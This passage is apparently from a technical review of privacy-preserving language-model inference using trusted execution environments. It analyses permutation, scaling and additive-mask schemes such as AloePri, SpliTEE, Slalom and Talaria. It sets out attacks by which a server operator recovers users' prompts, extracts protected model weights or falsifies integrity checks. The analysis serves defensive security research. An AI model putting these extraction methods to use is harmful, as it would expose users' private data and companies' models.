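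Luo and colleagues tested Centaur with three reconstruction attacks on the first layer of GPT-2 Large. Average ROUGE-L scores were 0.75 to 0.91 on the original data and 0.004 to 0.064 on the shuffled data, about the same as on random numbers. However, none of these attacks sorts the values, and all of them rely on each coordinate being in its usual place, so any shuffle would defeat them.

STIP and Centaur also cite a theorem about distance correlation, a statistical measure of dependence. On average, a shuffled random linear transform of a vector has no more distance correlation with the original than a single random weighted sum of its entries does. Both papers take this to suggest that the vector is protected, since a single number can't reveal thousands. But the operator only has to choose among about 128,000 tokens, which takes 17 bits, and one 32-bit number could supply them. Thomas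 and colleagues show that random weighted sums can keep two different states distinguishable, although they haven't tested an attack that uses only such sums. They add that the theorem treats each token separately, whereas their attack uses each state's dependence on the tokens before it.

A designer using a TEE therefore can't rely on PermLLM's assumption about who sees the data or on Centaur's separate parties. The operator can compare anything the accelerator receives with the known model.

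### Adding secret scale factors

TwinShield, a split-inference system for transformers, offloads both linear layers and softmax to the accelerator. It protects the linear layers with additive masks, and softmax with a combination of scaling by secret numbers and permutation. Batan Arachchige and colleagues criticise this combination as ad hoc and open to algebraic attacks, though they don't demonstrate one. They also note that TwinShield's designers don't prove the combination secure.

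Their concern is reasonable, because simple scaling is easy to remove. If the TEE multiplied all four numbers in the "cat" example by 3 and shuffled them, the operator could sort the result and divide by the largest entry. This would cancel the secret factor and leave −0.57, 0.14, 0.33 and 1, the same as for the original state. Adding a secret constant to every score in a row wouldn't change the softmax, but it would be no better at hiding the scores, since the differences between them stay the same. Using a different factor for every entry would prevent these comparisons, but the accelerator could no longer compute the right softmax without more information. Whether TwinShield's mixture avoids the problem depends on how many scale factors it uses and where it applies them.

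### Covariant obfuscation

A more elaborate approach disguises the entire model along with the data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, AloePri. The client prepares a disguised copy of an open model once and gives it to the server. For each prompt, the client replaces every token with another according to a secret permutation of the vocabulary. The server runs the disguised model with standard software and returns a response encoded with the same permutation. This requires no round trips within a layer, so speed is almost unaffected. Preparing a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters took about eight hours, after which each token took 19.6 milliseconds instead of 19.1.

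Lin and colleagues assume that the server can access the original model, and their attacks treat its weights as known. Simply shuffling the embedding table would therefore fail at once. AloePri also adds noise to the table and multiplies it by a secret key matrix P. The next weight matrix includes a matching matrix Q, with PQ equal to the identity, so that the model still works. For the embedding weights W_E and the gate weights W_gate, the server receives

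Π(W_E + N)P and QW_gate Z,

where Π shuffles the vocabulary, N is the noise and Z shuffles the gate's outputs.

The operator can multiply the two matrices together. P and Q cancel, leaving Π(W_E + N)W_gate Z, which is the known matrix W_E W_gate with some noise and with its rows and columns shuffled. Sorting each row and matching it to the original then reveals the secret vocabulary. Only the noise prevents this, and AloePri needs a lot of it. In tests on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the attack recovered more than 30% of tokens when the noise had half the standard deviation of the embedding weights. Lin and colleagues recommend noise as large as the weights themselves. At or near that setting, the matching attack still recovered some tokens:

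| Model | Tokens recovered | Personal details recovered | General-knowledge score (MMLU), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (half the noise) | 2.6% | 0% | 65.9, 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 4.8% | 1.1% | 91.7, 90.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6% | 1.2% | 89.6, 86.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.1% | 1.6% | 87.6, 84.6 |

The paper's headline figure of fewer than 5% of tokens is for the DeepSeek model. On Qwen3-14B, the operator recovers a quarter of them.

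Attention needs extra protection because the key matrices also cancel in the attention scores. With only noise and key matrices, an attack that optimises a guessed input recovered 87% of tokens from the scores. AloePri therefore also shuffles the attention heads and some of the column blocks within them, which reduced recovery to zero. But that attack compares scores position by position, as the tests of Centaur did. An operator who worked out the order of the heads and blocks could presumably recover most of the tokens again.

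Lin and colleagues also prove a differential-privacy bound, but it guarantees very little privacy. Unless the client also replaces some tokens at random, the privacy parameter is (n − 1)ε₂, where n is the vocabulary size and ε₂ grows with the largest singular values of the embedding table relative to the noise. At the recommended noise level, ε₂ is larger than n, so the parameter exceeds 10¹⁰ for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Useful guarantees normally have single-digit values.

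Using the same secret vocabulary for every prompt adds another risk, because it makes the encoded text a substitution cipher. The cipher's alphabet is very large, but common tokens remain common. Guessing from frequencies alone put the right token in the top ten guesses only 3% of the time, even with statistics from the same medical dataset. An operator who knows part of a prompt, such as a standard form, learns much more, because each known token reveals its code, which the operator can then recognize in every other prompt.

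The disguised model's predictions may leak the vocabulary too. The operator can give the model each token in turn and record the probabilities of all possible next tokens in a table. If the model still works well, this table should be close to the original model's, with rows and columns shuffled by the secret vocabulary. The operator could then sort and match the predictions instead of the weights. Lin and colleagues don't list this attack, and defending against it with more noise would also make the model's answers worse.

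## Hiding activations by adding fresh random masks

A shuffled hidden state still contains its original values. If the TEE instead adds a secret random number to every entry, the operator no longer sees those values, and with the right kind of arithmetic the masked numbers carry no information about the prompt. To recover the correct result, the TEE must know in advance how much the random numbers will change it.

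### The one-time mask

As in the earlier example of an additive mask, the TEE sends x + r, receives (x + r)W and subtracts rW. Here, x is a single row, r is a random row of the same length, and both sides do all the arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a finite field under this arithmetic.

With p = 101, an input x = 5, a weight w = 7 and a mask r = 90, the TEE sends 5 + 90 = 95. The accelerator computes 95 × 7 = 665 and returns 59, the remainder after dividing by 101. The TEE has already computed the correction, 90 × 7 = 630, which leaves a remainder of 24. It subtracts 24 from 59 and gets 35, which is 5 × 7.

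The operator sees 95 and knows the weight. If x was 5, the mask was 90. If x was 12, the mask was 83, and if x was 100, the mask was 96. Each of the 101 possible inputs fits exactly one mask, and all masks are equally likely. The probability of any message m is therefore the same for every x:

P(x + r = m) = P(r = m − x) = 1/p.

For a row of d numbers with independent masks, the probability of any given message is 1/pᵈ, whatever the row. By Bayes' rule, seeing the message doesn't change the operator's beliefs about x. This holds even if the operator also sees the returned product, knows the weights and has unlimited computing power. Vocabulary matching fails because every candidate token fits the message equally well.

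The proof requires r to be uniform, secret and used only once. If the TEE sent x + r and later x′ + r, the operator could subtract them to get x − x′ and compare that with the differences between candidate tokens. With a fresh mask for every row in every multiplication, the proof covers the whole run, even though each layer's input depends on earlier layers.

Cryptographers call this kind of masking a one-time pad. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, ShadowNet, SLIP and TransLinkGuard use the same additive pad to keep models confidential.

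### Slalom

Hidden states are not whole numbers, so the TEE has to round them before it can use this proof. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) multiplied every input and weight by 2⁸ = 256 and rounded to the nearest integer. After each linear layer, the TEE scales the result back down and rounds again. The true results have to fit within the range set by the prime, 2²⁴ − 3 (about 16.8 million), because the TEE couldn't tell a result that had wrapped round from a smaller one. The masked values can wrap round, since subtracting the correction undoes it. On the image classifiers they tested, rounding reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

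Slalom's TEE generates its masks from a short secret seed with a pseudorandom generator, so it can recreate them when needed. This makes the guarantee computational instead of absolute. Tramèr and Boneh's proof replaces the generator's output with uniformly random numbers, which gives the operator's views the same distribution for any two inputs. An operator who could tell the real views apart could therefore also tell the generator's output from random numbers. Slalom uses the AES cipher as its generator, and cryptographers believe that telling its output from random numbers is infeasible.

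The TEE computes the corrections rW before any user data arrives, encrypts them and stores them in ordinary memory or on disk. When an input arrives, the TEE only has to add a mask, fetch the matching correction and subtract it from the accelerator's result. With masking alone, Slalom ran the image classifier VGG16 13 times faster than a single-threaded SGX enclave, and a variant of the much smaller MobileNet 5 times faster. These speedups exclude the time spent computing the corrections.

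### The cost of the correction

Computing rW takes as many multiplications as computing xW. In Llama-2-7B, the weight multiplications for one token take about 6.5 billion multiply-adds over all 32 layers, and preparing fresh masks for that token takes the TEE another 6.5 billion. The TEE can do this work in advance, but the amount of work is the same. Preparing masks in advance helps a service that is busy by day and idle at night a lot, but a service under constant load can run no faster than its TEE can prepare masks. Tramèr and Boneh therefore recommend the method for data that arrives at irregular intervals.

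Preparing masks for 1,000 tokens together has the advantage that the TEE reads each weight from memory once for all of them, instead of once per token as in decoding.

The corrections also take up space. If the TEE sends the accelerator all the weight multiplications of Llama-2-7B, it needs 42,496 corrections per layer for each token. At four bytes each, that is 5.4 megabytes per token, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens uses up about 11 gigabytes of corrections.

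The TEE can't have the accelerator compute rW, because an operator who saw r could subtract it from x + r and recover x. If the TEE hid r behind a second mask r₂, it would need r₂W to remove that mask, and computing r₂W poses the same problem.

### Masks with cheaper corrections

A mask doesn't have to be truly random as long as nobody can efficiently tell it from random numbers. Braverman and Newman (2025), in *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server*, use this freedom to build masks with cheap corrections. Written for rows, their mask is

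r = aL + s, with correction rW = a(LW) + sW.

L is a public random matrix with k rows, where k is smaller than d. For each mask r = aL + s, the TEE draws a fresh secret row a of k numbers and a fresh secret row s that is mostly zeros. LW is the same for every mask and contains no secrets, so the accelerator can compute it once. To get rW, the TEE then multiplies a by the k rows of LW and adds sW, instead of multiplying r by all d rows of W. Computing sW requires only the rows of W that match nonzero entries of s.

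These masks are secure under the assumption that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish aL + s from uniform numbers. Without s, every mask would lie in a k-dimensional space that the operator knows. The operator can still pick k entries, hope that s is zero in all of them, and solve for a. Braverman and Newman warn that such attacks become easy once k entries contain only about one non-zero value of s on average, so the TEE can't make s arbitrarily sparse.

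*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi et al., 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its mask combines a few randomly chosen rows of a public matrix G, and the correction combines the same rows of GW, which anyone can compute beforehand. For a square matrix of width 16,384, the client's work took 7.3 milliseconds, including a check of the server's answer, while computing the product itself would have taken 135 milliseconds. In a test with Qwen2.5-72B, a trusted GPU passed the multiplications to an untrusted one and did 19–27 milliseconds of work itself for each generated token.

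That last figure doesn't include making the masks, which Merbaum and colleagues describe as a significant part of the client's work. Storage is also a problem because the client has to keep a GW for every weight matrix, and each GW is larger than the W it replaces.

Another approach produces a whole block of masks at once. *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* (Braverman, Jain and Newman, 2026) starts with the identity matrix and repeatedly adds a random multiple of one randomly chosen row to another. The rows of the final matrix can serve as masks. The TEE gets the corrections by applying the same steps to the rows of W, which takes far fewer operations than a full product if the number of steps is small.

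Braverman and colleagues conjecture that on the order of n log² n steps are enough to make an n × n matrix look random. They prove only that, over enormous fields, any small set of entries soon becomes nearly uniform. At n = 4,096, their theorem requires a field size more than two billion bits long, whereas Maverick uses a 31-bit field. The security of these masks is therefore still a conjecture for practical field sizes.

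### Why floating-point masks leak

The proof for one-time masks doesn't apply to the floating-point numbers that language models normally use. The proof requires a uniform mask, and no distribution is uniform over all real numbers. If we divided the real numbers into intervals of length one, each would need the same probability, so the total would be zero or infinite instead of one.

A real-valued mask therefore has to make some values more likely than others. Suppose r is uniform between −1,000 and 1,000, x is either 0 or 5, and the message is x + r. A message above 1,000 can only come from x = 5, and one below −995 can only come from x = 0. Only one message in 400 reveals x. But if two candidate rows differ by 5 in each of 4,096 entries, the probability that at least one entry reveals the row is more than 99.99%.

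Larger masks leak less but reduce precision. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart, so adding 0.37 to a mask of that size changes nothing, and the TEE would get zero after removing the mask. Modular arithmetic avoids this because sums wrap round and keep every digit.

### SpliTEE's noise

Batan Arachchige and colleagues accept an imperfect mask so that SpliTEE can keep using floating-point arithmetic. They measure the leak with differential privacy, which limits how much a change in the input can alter the probabilities of what an observer sees. In their Gaussian version, a masked row is ε-private if telling any two inputs apart is at least as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean ε, both with standard deviation 1. (The paper's formal definition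 gives the second distribution a mean of 0 and a variance of ε, evidently a misprint.) An operator choosing between two equally likely inputs is right at most 69% of the time at ε = 1, and at most 99.4% at ε = 5.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of Δ/ε achieves this, where Δ, the sensitivity, is the largest possible distance between two inputs. Batan Arachchige and colleagues derive an upper bound on it for each part of a layer, given here for models whose normalisation has no added constant:

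| Input to mask | Used for | Upper bound on Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised row | query, key, value, gate, up and final vocabulary projections | 2√d ‖α‖₄ |
| Output of attention | output projection | 2√d ‖W_V‖₂ ‖α‖₄ |
| Output of the activation function | down projection | 2√d (√d ‖α‖₄)² ‖W_up‖₂ ‖W_gate‖₂ |

Here α is the row of learned column scales, ‖α‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers, and ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The first bound holds because normalisation gives every row a length of at most √d before scaling, and two rows are never further apart than the sum of their lengths. Attention takes a weighted average of value vectors, so its output is at most as long as the longest of them. The third bound is much larger because the activation step multiplies two projections.

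With that much noise, rounding errors ruined the output of the down projection. Using 64-bit numbers would fix this but need more storage and data transfer, so SpliTEE keeps the down projection in the TEE. In Llama-3.2-3B, the down projection accounts for a quarter of each layer's weight arithmetic.

The first bound is loose. If all the column scales are equal, it exceeds the true maximum by a factor of d^¼, or about 7.4 at this model's width of 3,072. Replacing ‖α‖₄ with the largest column scale would give a valid bound and allow less noise for the same ε. The attention bound can be too small, because its proof considers only one head. Llama-3.2-3B joins 24 heads, which can draw on different tokens, so the joined row could be up to √24, or 4.9, times as long as the proof allows. The looseness of ‖α‖₄ probably makes up for this.

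SpliTEE never reuses a mask. The TEE prepares masks and corrections in advance and stores them in a "noise bank". The corrections take as much computation as Slalom's.

### Rounding errors and the quality of responses

When the TEE subtracts the correction, it takes one large number from another to recover a small one. If the true product is 0.1234567 and the noise contributes 5,000, a number with seven digits can hold only 5,000.123, and the subtraction gives 0.123. Batan Arachchige and colleagues bound the resulting error in one output entry, for noise η and the corresponding weights w, by

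γ⟨|w|, |x| + |x + η| + |η|⟩ + u⟨|w|, |x|⟩,

plus a much smaller term. The angle brackets mean multiplying entry by entry and summing, u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers, and γ is about d × u. Since the noise is proportional to 1/ε, halving ε roughly doubles the error.

This bound is pessimistic because numerical software usually adds numbers in pairs, so fewer rounding errors accumulate. The practical estimate therefore replaces d with about log₂ d, which is 13 for Llama-3.2-3B. At ε = 1, the average error was 0.00011 and the average estimate was 0.00048, but about 10% of individual errors exceeded their estimates.

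A tiny error can change the next token if the two most likely candidates have nearly equal scores, and every later token may then differ too. Batan Arachchige and colleagues generated 200-token responses to 100 prompts, always choosing the most likely token, and compared them with responses from an ordinary GPU. The last column below, calculated from the definition of ε, shows how often an operator could correctly guess which of the two most different possible inputs produced one masked row.

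| Masking | Identical responses | Matching tokens | Semantic similarity | Operator's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1/√n (0.077 on average) | 10% | 42.6% | 95.6% | 51.5% |
| ε = 0.5 | 67% | 85.4% | 99.4% | 59.9% |
| ε = 1 | 84% | 91.5% | 99.7% | 69.1% |
| ε = 5 | 98% | 99.4% | 99.96% | 99.4% |
| ε = 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | over 99.9999% |
| Slalom, adapted | 0% | 20.2% | 93.1% | 50% |

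Modular masks can perform better than Slalom did here. The adapted version of Slalom used a prime of about 10.5 million and 8-bit rounding. If it kept eight binary places for both inputs and weights, as the original did, any product outside roughly ±80 would have wrapped round. Merbaum and colleagues used a 31-bit field and a scale that adapts to the data, and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.04% on two Qwen models and 0.2% on Llama 4.

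### Speed

The speed tests ran 45 prompts of about 100 tokens each, in batches of 15, on an Intel TDX machine with a GPU. For Llama-3.2-3B, running everything inside TDX took 14 times as long as running everything on the GPU, and SpliTEE took 8.4 times as long. Masking made split inference only 8–9% slower. For Qwen3-4B, a response of 800 tokens took almost 83 seconds inside TDX and at most 36 with SpliTEE. On Llama, the adapted Slalom took almost 5 seconds longer than SpliTEE for a response of the same length.

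These gains depend on a noise bank that the TEE has already filled. To refill the bank under constant load, the TEE would have to perform every multiplication it avoids during inference, so much of the speedup would probably disappear.

### How much the noise hides

The reconstruction attack described earlier failed at ε = 1. Batan Arachchige and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repair the reconstructed text to see whether it still held usable information. The repair raised semantic similarity from 80% to 90% for unmasked inputs but recovered nothing more from masked ones. The strongest version of the attack combined three inputs from the first layer. None of the tests combined inputs from different layers, although the operator sees them all.

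Privacy losses combine across inputs, so one setting uses ε = 1/√n per row, which gives a total of 1 for a single multiplication over a prompt of n tokens. But a 100-token prompt with a 200-token response requires about 25,300 masked rows in Llama-3.2-3B, counting every layer and every generated token. At ε = 1 per row, the total is √25,300, or about 159, which is too large to provide a meaningful privacy guarantee.

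Reducing the total to 1 would take 159 times as much noise. In another test, Batan Arachchige and colleagues artificially scaled up the rounding errors, and semantic similarity to the correct response fell to 3% when the average error reached 0.03. Noise 159 times stronger than at ε = 1 would cause errors of about that size, so SpliTEE can't provide the full guarantee with 32-bit numbers.

A large total is not proof that the prompt leaks, because it is calculated for inputs that always differ as much as possible, and real rows are closer together. If the column scales are equal, two unrelated normalised rows should be roughly Δ/10 apart, so Δ/15 is a reasonably cautious figure. At that distance and ε = 1, the difference between two rows in one masked input is only a fifteenth of the noise's standard deviation.

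An operator choosing between two unrelated 100-token prompts could run both through the model and compare the results with all 5,600 masked normalised rows from prefill. The small differences would combine to about five standard deviations, enough to pick the right prompt more than 99% of the time. With ε = 1/√n, the operator would be right only about 60% of the time, but few responses would match the unmasked model's exactly. These figures are estimates, and nobody has tested this attack.

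Recovering unknown text is harder, because the operator has to find each token among 128,256 candidates using only the 56 normalised rows that depend most directly on it. At ε = 1, the right token would differ from a typical wrong one by half a standard deviation, which is far too little to identify it. At ε = 15, the difference would be 7.5 standard deviations, and only about a dozen wrong tokens would fit better than the right one. A language model could often pick the right token from that list, so the settings that left every response unchanged probably don't protect the prompt.

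## Masks drawn from a small or reused set

A fresh random mask can hide a row completely, but computing its correction takes the TEE as much arithmetic as the multiplication it wants to avoid. A tempting shortcut is to prepare a few base masks and combine them. Suppose the TEE has K base masks r₁, …, r_K and their corrections r₁W, …, r_K W. For each new row it draws secret random numbers α₁, …, α_K and uses

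r = α₁r₁ + … + α_K r_K, with correction rW = α₁(r₁W) + … + α_K(r_K W).

The TEE no longer multiplies by W, but every row still gets a different mask. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* measures the savings on the down projection of Llama 3 8B. Computing the correction for a fresh mask inside the TEE took about 70 milliseconds per layer and used 224 megabytes of memory. With ten base masks, it took 0.23 milliseconds and used 0.7 megabytes. For a prompt of 128 tokens, the time to first token fell from 187 seconds to 3.6 seconds.

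All the masks lie in the same K-dimensional space, so an operator who knows that space can ignore it and look at the data in the remaining directions.

### How Talaria builds its masks

Talaria's base masks are public, which makes it the clearest example. They are the m rows of M_pub, and the TEE stores their corrections as R_pub = M_pub W. For each token of the response, the TEE draws a fresh secret matrix M_pvt with n rows and m columns. It sends

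Ê = E + M_pvt M_pub,

receives ÊW, and subtracts M_pvt R_pub to get EW. By default, m is half of d. In terms of Braverman and Newman's mask aL + s, Talaria uses aL and leaves out the sparse part s, because computing sW would require rows of W.

Besides keeping any two prompts indistinguishable to the operator, Huang and colleagues want R_pub not to determine the weights and the responses to be identical to the original model's. Their argument for indistinguishability assumes that the masks look uniformly random even to someone who knows M_pub. They also prove a bound for an ideal mask whose entries are independent and uniform between −λ/2 and λ/2. An operator choosing between two equally likely matrices is right with probability at most

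½ + ½ min(‖e₁ − e₂‖₁/λ, 1),

where ‖e₁ − e₂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.

This bound requires very large masks. If the hidden states of two 300-token prompts in a model of width 4,096 differ by 1 per entry on average, λ has to be about 61 million to limit the operator to 51%. At that size, 32-bit rounding would erase much of the data. Modular arithmetic would avoid this, but the entries of the masks M_pvt M_pub would still not be independent.

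Huang and colleagues tested Talaria by attacking Qwen3-8B on four collections of text: image-generator prompts, Wikipedia articles, clinical notes and text written by a language model. Without protection, the token classifier described earlier recovered an average of 97.6% of prompt tokens. With Talaria, it recovered 1.34%, ranging from 0.47% on Wikipedia to 2.11% on the model-written text. Recovery of response tokens fell from 97.5% to 1.25%. An optimisation-based attack did worse than the classifier on three of the four collections. All the responses matched the original model's.

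### Looking where the mask is absent

A small example shows what these attacks miss. Suppose each row has three numbers and the only base mask is (1, 1, 1). The TEE then adds the same secret number to all three entries, so the differences between them don't change. The model has three tokens, and the operator sees (8, 7, 9).

| | Row | First minus second | Second minus third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token a | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | −2 |
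| Token b | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Token c | (2, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Observed | (8, 7, 9) | 1 | −2 |

Only token a has the right differences. The secret number was 7, but the operator doesn't need to know it.

The same method works at full size. The operator uses standard linear algebra to find a matrix N with d rows and d − m columns for which M_pub N = 0. Then

ÊN = EN + M_pvt M_pub N = EN,

so the mask disappears, whatever M_pvt was. Qwen3-8B has a width of 4,096. At m = d/2, the operator therefore learns 2,048 unmasked combinations of the numbers in each row.

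In the first layer, the operator can multiply the known input row for each of the roughly 152,000 vocabulary tokens by N and look up the observed values in the resulting table. Two tokens would give the same values only if their rows differed purely in the masked directions, which is practically impossible with a random base. Unrelated rows should stay about 71% as far apart, because the distance shrinks by roughly the square root of the share of directions left. In later layers, the operator can use vocabulary matching and multiply each candidate's row by N before comparing it.

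Rounding shouldn't prevent this. The TEE adds a mask and rounds the result before the accelerator multiplies it, so the TEE's own results contain the same rounding error. An error large enough to hide the token would probably also change the response, but Huang and colleagues found no changes.

This attack is deduced from Talaria's published equations, and no published test of it seems to exist. If the equations describe the real system, Talaria fails its own definition of security, because an operator with two candidate prompts could compute EN for each, see which one matches, and almost always choose correctly.

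### Huang and colleagues' reply

Huang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in an appendix, where they write that masks must not be confined to a publicly known low-dimensional subspace, because an adversary could look at the other directions and recover information about E exactly. The main text nevertheless describes the masks as "full-space", which is impossible when m is smaller than d. In an earlier version, they made that claim in the main text without qualification. The conference version adds that the bound applies to an ideal mask and that the deployed masks can leave d − m directions uncovered.

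They call this an explicit design trade-off, not a contradiction. Increasing m hides the prompt better, but m has to stay below d so that R_pub doesn't determine W. They limit their claim to a practical range of settings that balances prompt privacy, weight secrecy and efficiency. They say that hiding every direction would require stronger mechanisms, which they leave out of scope.

They also tested the directions that the mask misses directly, by projecting unmasked hidden states onto them and running the token classifier on the result. The counts of these directions below are calculated for a width of 4,096.

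| m as a share of d | Uncovered directions | Tokens recovered, image prompts | Tokens recovered, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 410 | 1.16% | 0.53% |
| 0.75 | 1,024 | 1.38% | 0.43% |
| 0.5 | 2,048 | 1.24% | 0.47% |
| 0.25 | 3,072 | 2.44% | 0.88% |
| 0.05 | 3,891 | 5.44% | 1.42% |
| 0.01 | 4,055 | 6.35% | 1.87% |
| No protection | 4,096 | 96.87% | 97.21% |

Token recovery is at most 1.38% when m is at least d/2. Huang and colleagues conclude that the uncovered subspace is a real theoretical boundary but contains too little information for effective token recovery at their recommended settings.

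The row for m = 0.01d makes this conclusion hard to accept. The mask there covers only 41 of the 4,096 directions, so the classifier received nearly complete hidden states. It identified about 97% of tokens from complete ones and should have done almost as well here, but it recovered only 6.35% and 1.87%. Missing information can't plausibly explain the drop. One possible cause is that the classifier learned from ordinary hidden states and then received projected ones in a different coordinate system. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they retrained it. Whatever the cause, the classifier fails even when almost nothing is hidden, so this test can't show that a mask with m = d/2 hides the prompt.

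The figures for m = d/2 are also odd because they match the results of the main experiment, where the classifier attacked ordinary masked rows, to two decimal places on both collections. Two separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

Huang and colleagues don't report a direct comparison with the known first-layer inputs. That comparison would need no training, only a table of the vocabulary multiplied by N.

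### Why a larger base doesn't rescue the design

Increasing m helps very little until m is close to d. At m = 0.9d, the operator still gets 410 numbers per row, and identifying one of 152,000 tokens takes only about 17 bits. The secrecy Talaria gains in exchange is also doubtful, because the TEE could solve for the weights anyway, as explained earlier.

A larger base can also remove the savings. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix with m = 2,048, computing M_pvt M_pub takes 8.4 million multiply-adds per row, and the correction M_pvt R_pub takes another 8.4 million. The total is 16.8 million, the same as computing EW inside the TEE. The TEE can do this work before the prompt arrives and can use one mask for several matrices that share an input, but each matrix still needs its own correction. At m = d/2, the corrections alone take half the arithmetic that the TEE offloads.

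Memory use follows the same pattern. In tests on Qwen3-8B with 256 tokens of input, Talaria's TEE used 8.3 gigabytes, compared with 16.2 gigabytes when the whole model ran inside it. A small base takes little work but leaves most directions unmasked, while a base large enough to hide the prompt takes about as much work as fresh masks.

### Several masked copies of the same row

One of Talaria's rules for protecting the weights seems to make the leak worse. Huang and colleagues require an independent M_pub for each weight matrix so that nobody can link the matrices through their corrections. But the query, key and value projections take the same input, so under this rule the operator receives three masked copies of each row, and each copy leaves different directions uncovered.

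In the small example, suppose the TEE also sends token a's row with the base mask (1, 0, 0) and the secret number 5. The operator sees (6, 0, 2). This mask leaves the second and third entries unchanged, so they are 0 and 2. The operator knows from the first copy that the first entry is 1 more than the second, and so recovers the row (1, 0, 2) without a list of tokens.

In general, three copies give the operator 3(d − m) equations in d unknowns. With random bases, the operator can solve for the whole row whenever m is at most two-thirds of d. For example, with d = 4,096 and m = d/2, there are 6,144 equations in 4,096 unknowns. The operator then has the plain hidden state and can use any attack that works on one. This is also a deduction from the published rules, and it applies even if the TEE draws a fresh M_pvt for each copy.

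### Using one mask at every layer

Talaria's pseudocode contains a more serious problem, if the software follows it. It draws M_pvt once for each token of the response, builds one mask M, and adds that mask to the input of every layer. The operator can subtract the first layer's observation from the second's:

Ê₂ − Ê₁ = (E₂ + M) − (E₁ + M) = E₂ − E₁.

If two layers share a mask, the operator can subtract one masked input from the other, which cancels the mask in every dimension. The operator can then guess the prompt one token at a time by computing both layers' inputs for each candidate token and comparing their difference with the observed one. Even a uniformly random mask would cancel this way, so Slalom uses each mask only once.

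The pseudocode may be a simplification, since it also uses a single correction for all layers, which can't be right because different weight matrices require different corrections. The independent bases described in the appendix would give each matrix a different mask and prevent direct subtraction.

Independent bases aren't enough, however, if M_pvt stays the same. Suppose the TEE hides one number in each of two layers with the same secret s, sending x₁ + 2s and x₂ + 3s. The operator knows the multipliers 2 and 3 and computes

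3(x₁ + 2s) − 2(x₂ + 3s) = 3x₁ − 2x₂.

Reusing M_pvt across layers exposes the secret. At full size, each row of M_pvt contains 2,048 secret numbers, but one masked input from each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers already gives the operator 147,456 numbers for that row. To prevent this, the TEE would need a fresh M_pvt for every masked matrix, but according to the paper's text, it generates a fresh one only for each token.

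### A published break of a related design

Researchers have published an attack on another system with public base masks. In *Slalom at the Carnival* (2024), Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues wanted to speed up Slalom's mask preparation. Preparing the masks and then running inference with them takes longer in total than running the network in the TEE. They also point out that Slalom's own prototype computed its corrections on the untrusted processor instead of in the TEE, and that a comment in its code acknowledged this was insecure.

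In Carnival, a protocol by Bruhns and colleagues, the untrusted processor multiplies a public list of random masks by the weights. The TEE secretly chooses some of the masks and adds them up. The correction is the sum of the corresponding products, so the TEE can compute it using only additions. Bruhns and colleagues report that preparation becomes 2.2 to 11 times faster, and offer a security proof based on the subset-sum problem, which is to work out which numbers were secretly selected from a known list, given their sum.

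Merbaum and colleagues show that Carnival can leak linear information about the input when the masks are vectors, which violates its privacy claim. If the list has fewer masks than a row has entries, every sum of masks lies in a space that the operator knows, and the operator can observe the input's components in the remaining directions, which the masks don't affect. The operator can do this without working out which masks the TEE selected, which may still be hard.

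Merbaum and colleagues' own system, Maverick, also combines public masks, but its list contains more masks than a row has entries, so the masks can cover every direction. They judge such designs by linear tests, in which the operator picks a direction v and checks whether its product with a mask takes some value more often than it would by chance. Talaria fails this test because the product is always zero when v is an uncovered direction. Maverick uses error-correcting codes to ensure that any v has a non-zero product with a large share of the masks on the list. If that share is half and the TEE combines 100 masks, the chance that v has a zero product with all of them is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Merbaum and colleagues note that all known practical attacks on this kind of mask amount to linear tests, so passing them is good evidence that Maverick is secure, but not a proof.

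### When the base masks are secret

The masks reveal the space they lie in, so keeping the base masks secret doesn't solve the problem. *Precomputed Noise*, the paper introduced at the start of this section, demonstrates this on systems that protect a company's model on a customer's device. The attacker is the device's owner, who wants to obtain the weights or tamper with results.

The first target is a version of TransLinkGuard with ten secret base masks. The TEE masks each input, shuffles it to match the permuted weights, and passes it to the GPU. The attack has two stages.

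1. The attacker gives the TEE inputs of all zeros, so the output is a shuffled mask and nothing else. After slightly more than ten such outputs, the attacker knows the whole space of shuffled masks and can build a filter that removes anything in it.
2. The attacker then submits a row with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. After filtering, the output shows where the permutation moved that position. The attacker repeats this for every other position.

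The attack succeeded every time once the attacker had collected at least as many masks as the base contained. With ten base masks, recovering one layer's permutation took the following time on a single thread:

| Model | Numbers per row | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

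Repeating the attack layer by layer gives the attacker the whole model. A copy of Llama 3 8B recovered this way scored the same as the original on a mathematics test and ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

The second attack targets the integrity checks of Soter and TSQP. These systems mix test inputs with real ones and check whether the GPU returns the right answers for the test inputs. The TEE builds the test inputs from a small secret base, just as it would build masks. The attacker records two separate sets of inputs and finds the directions they share, which are the directions of the test inputs. The attacker can then return correct results for the test inputs and falsify the rest. The experiments used random numbers from a normal distribution as the real inputs. Hidden states from a real model tend to share some directions, so isolating the test inputs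 may be harder in practice.

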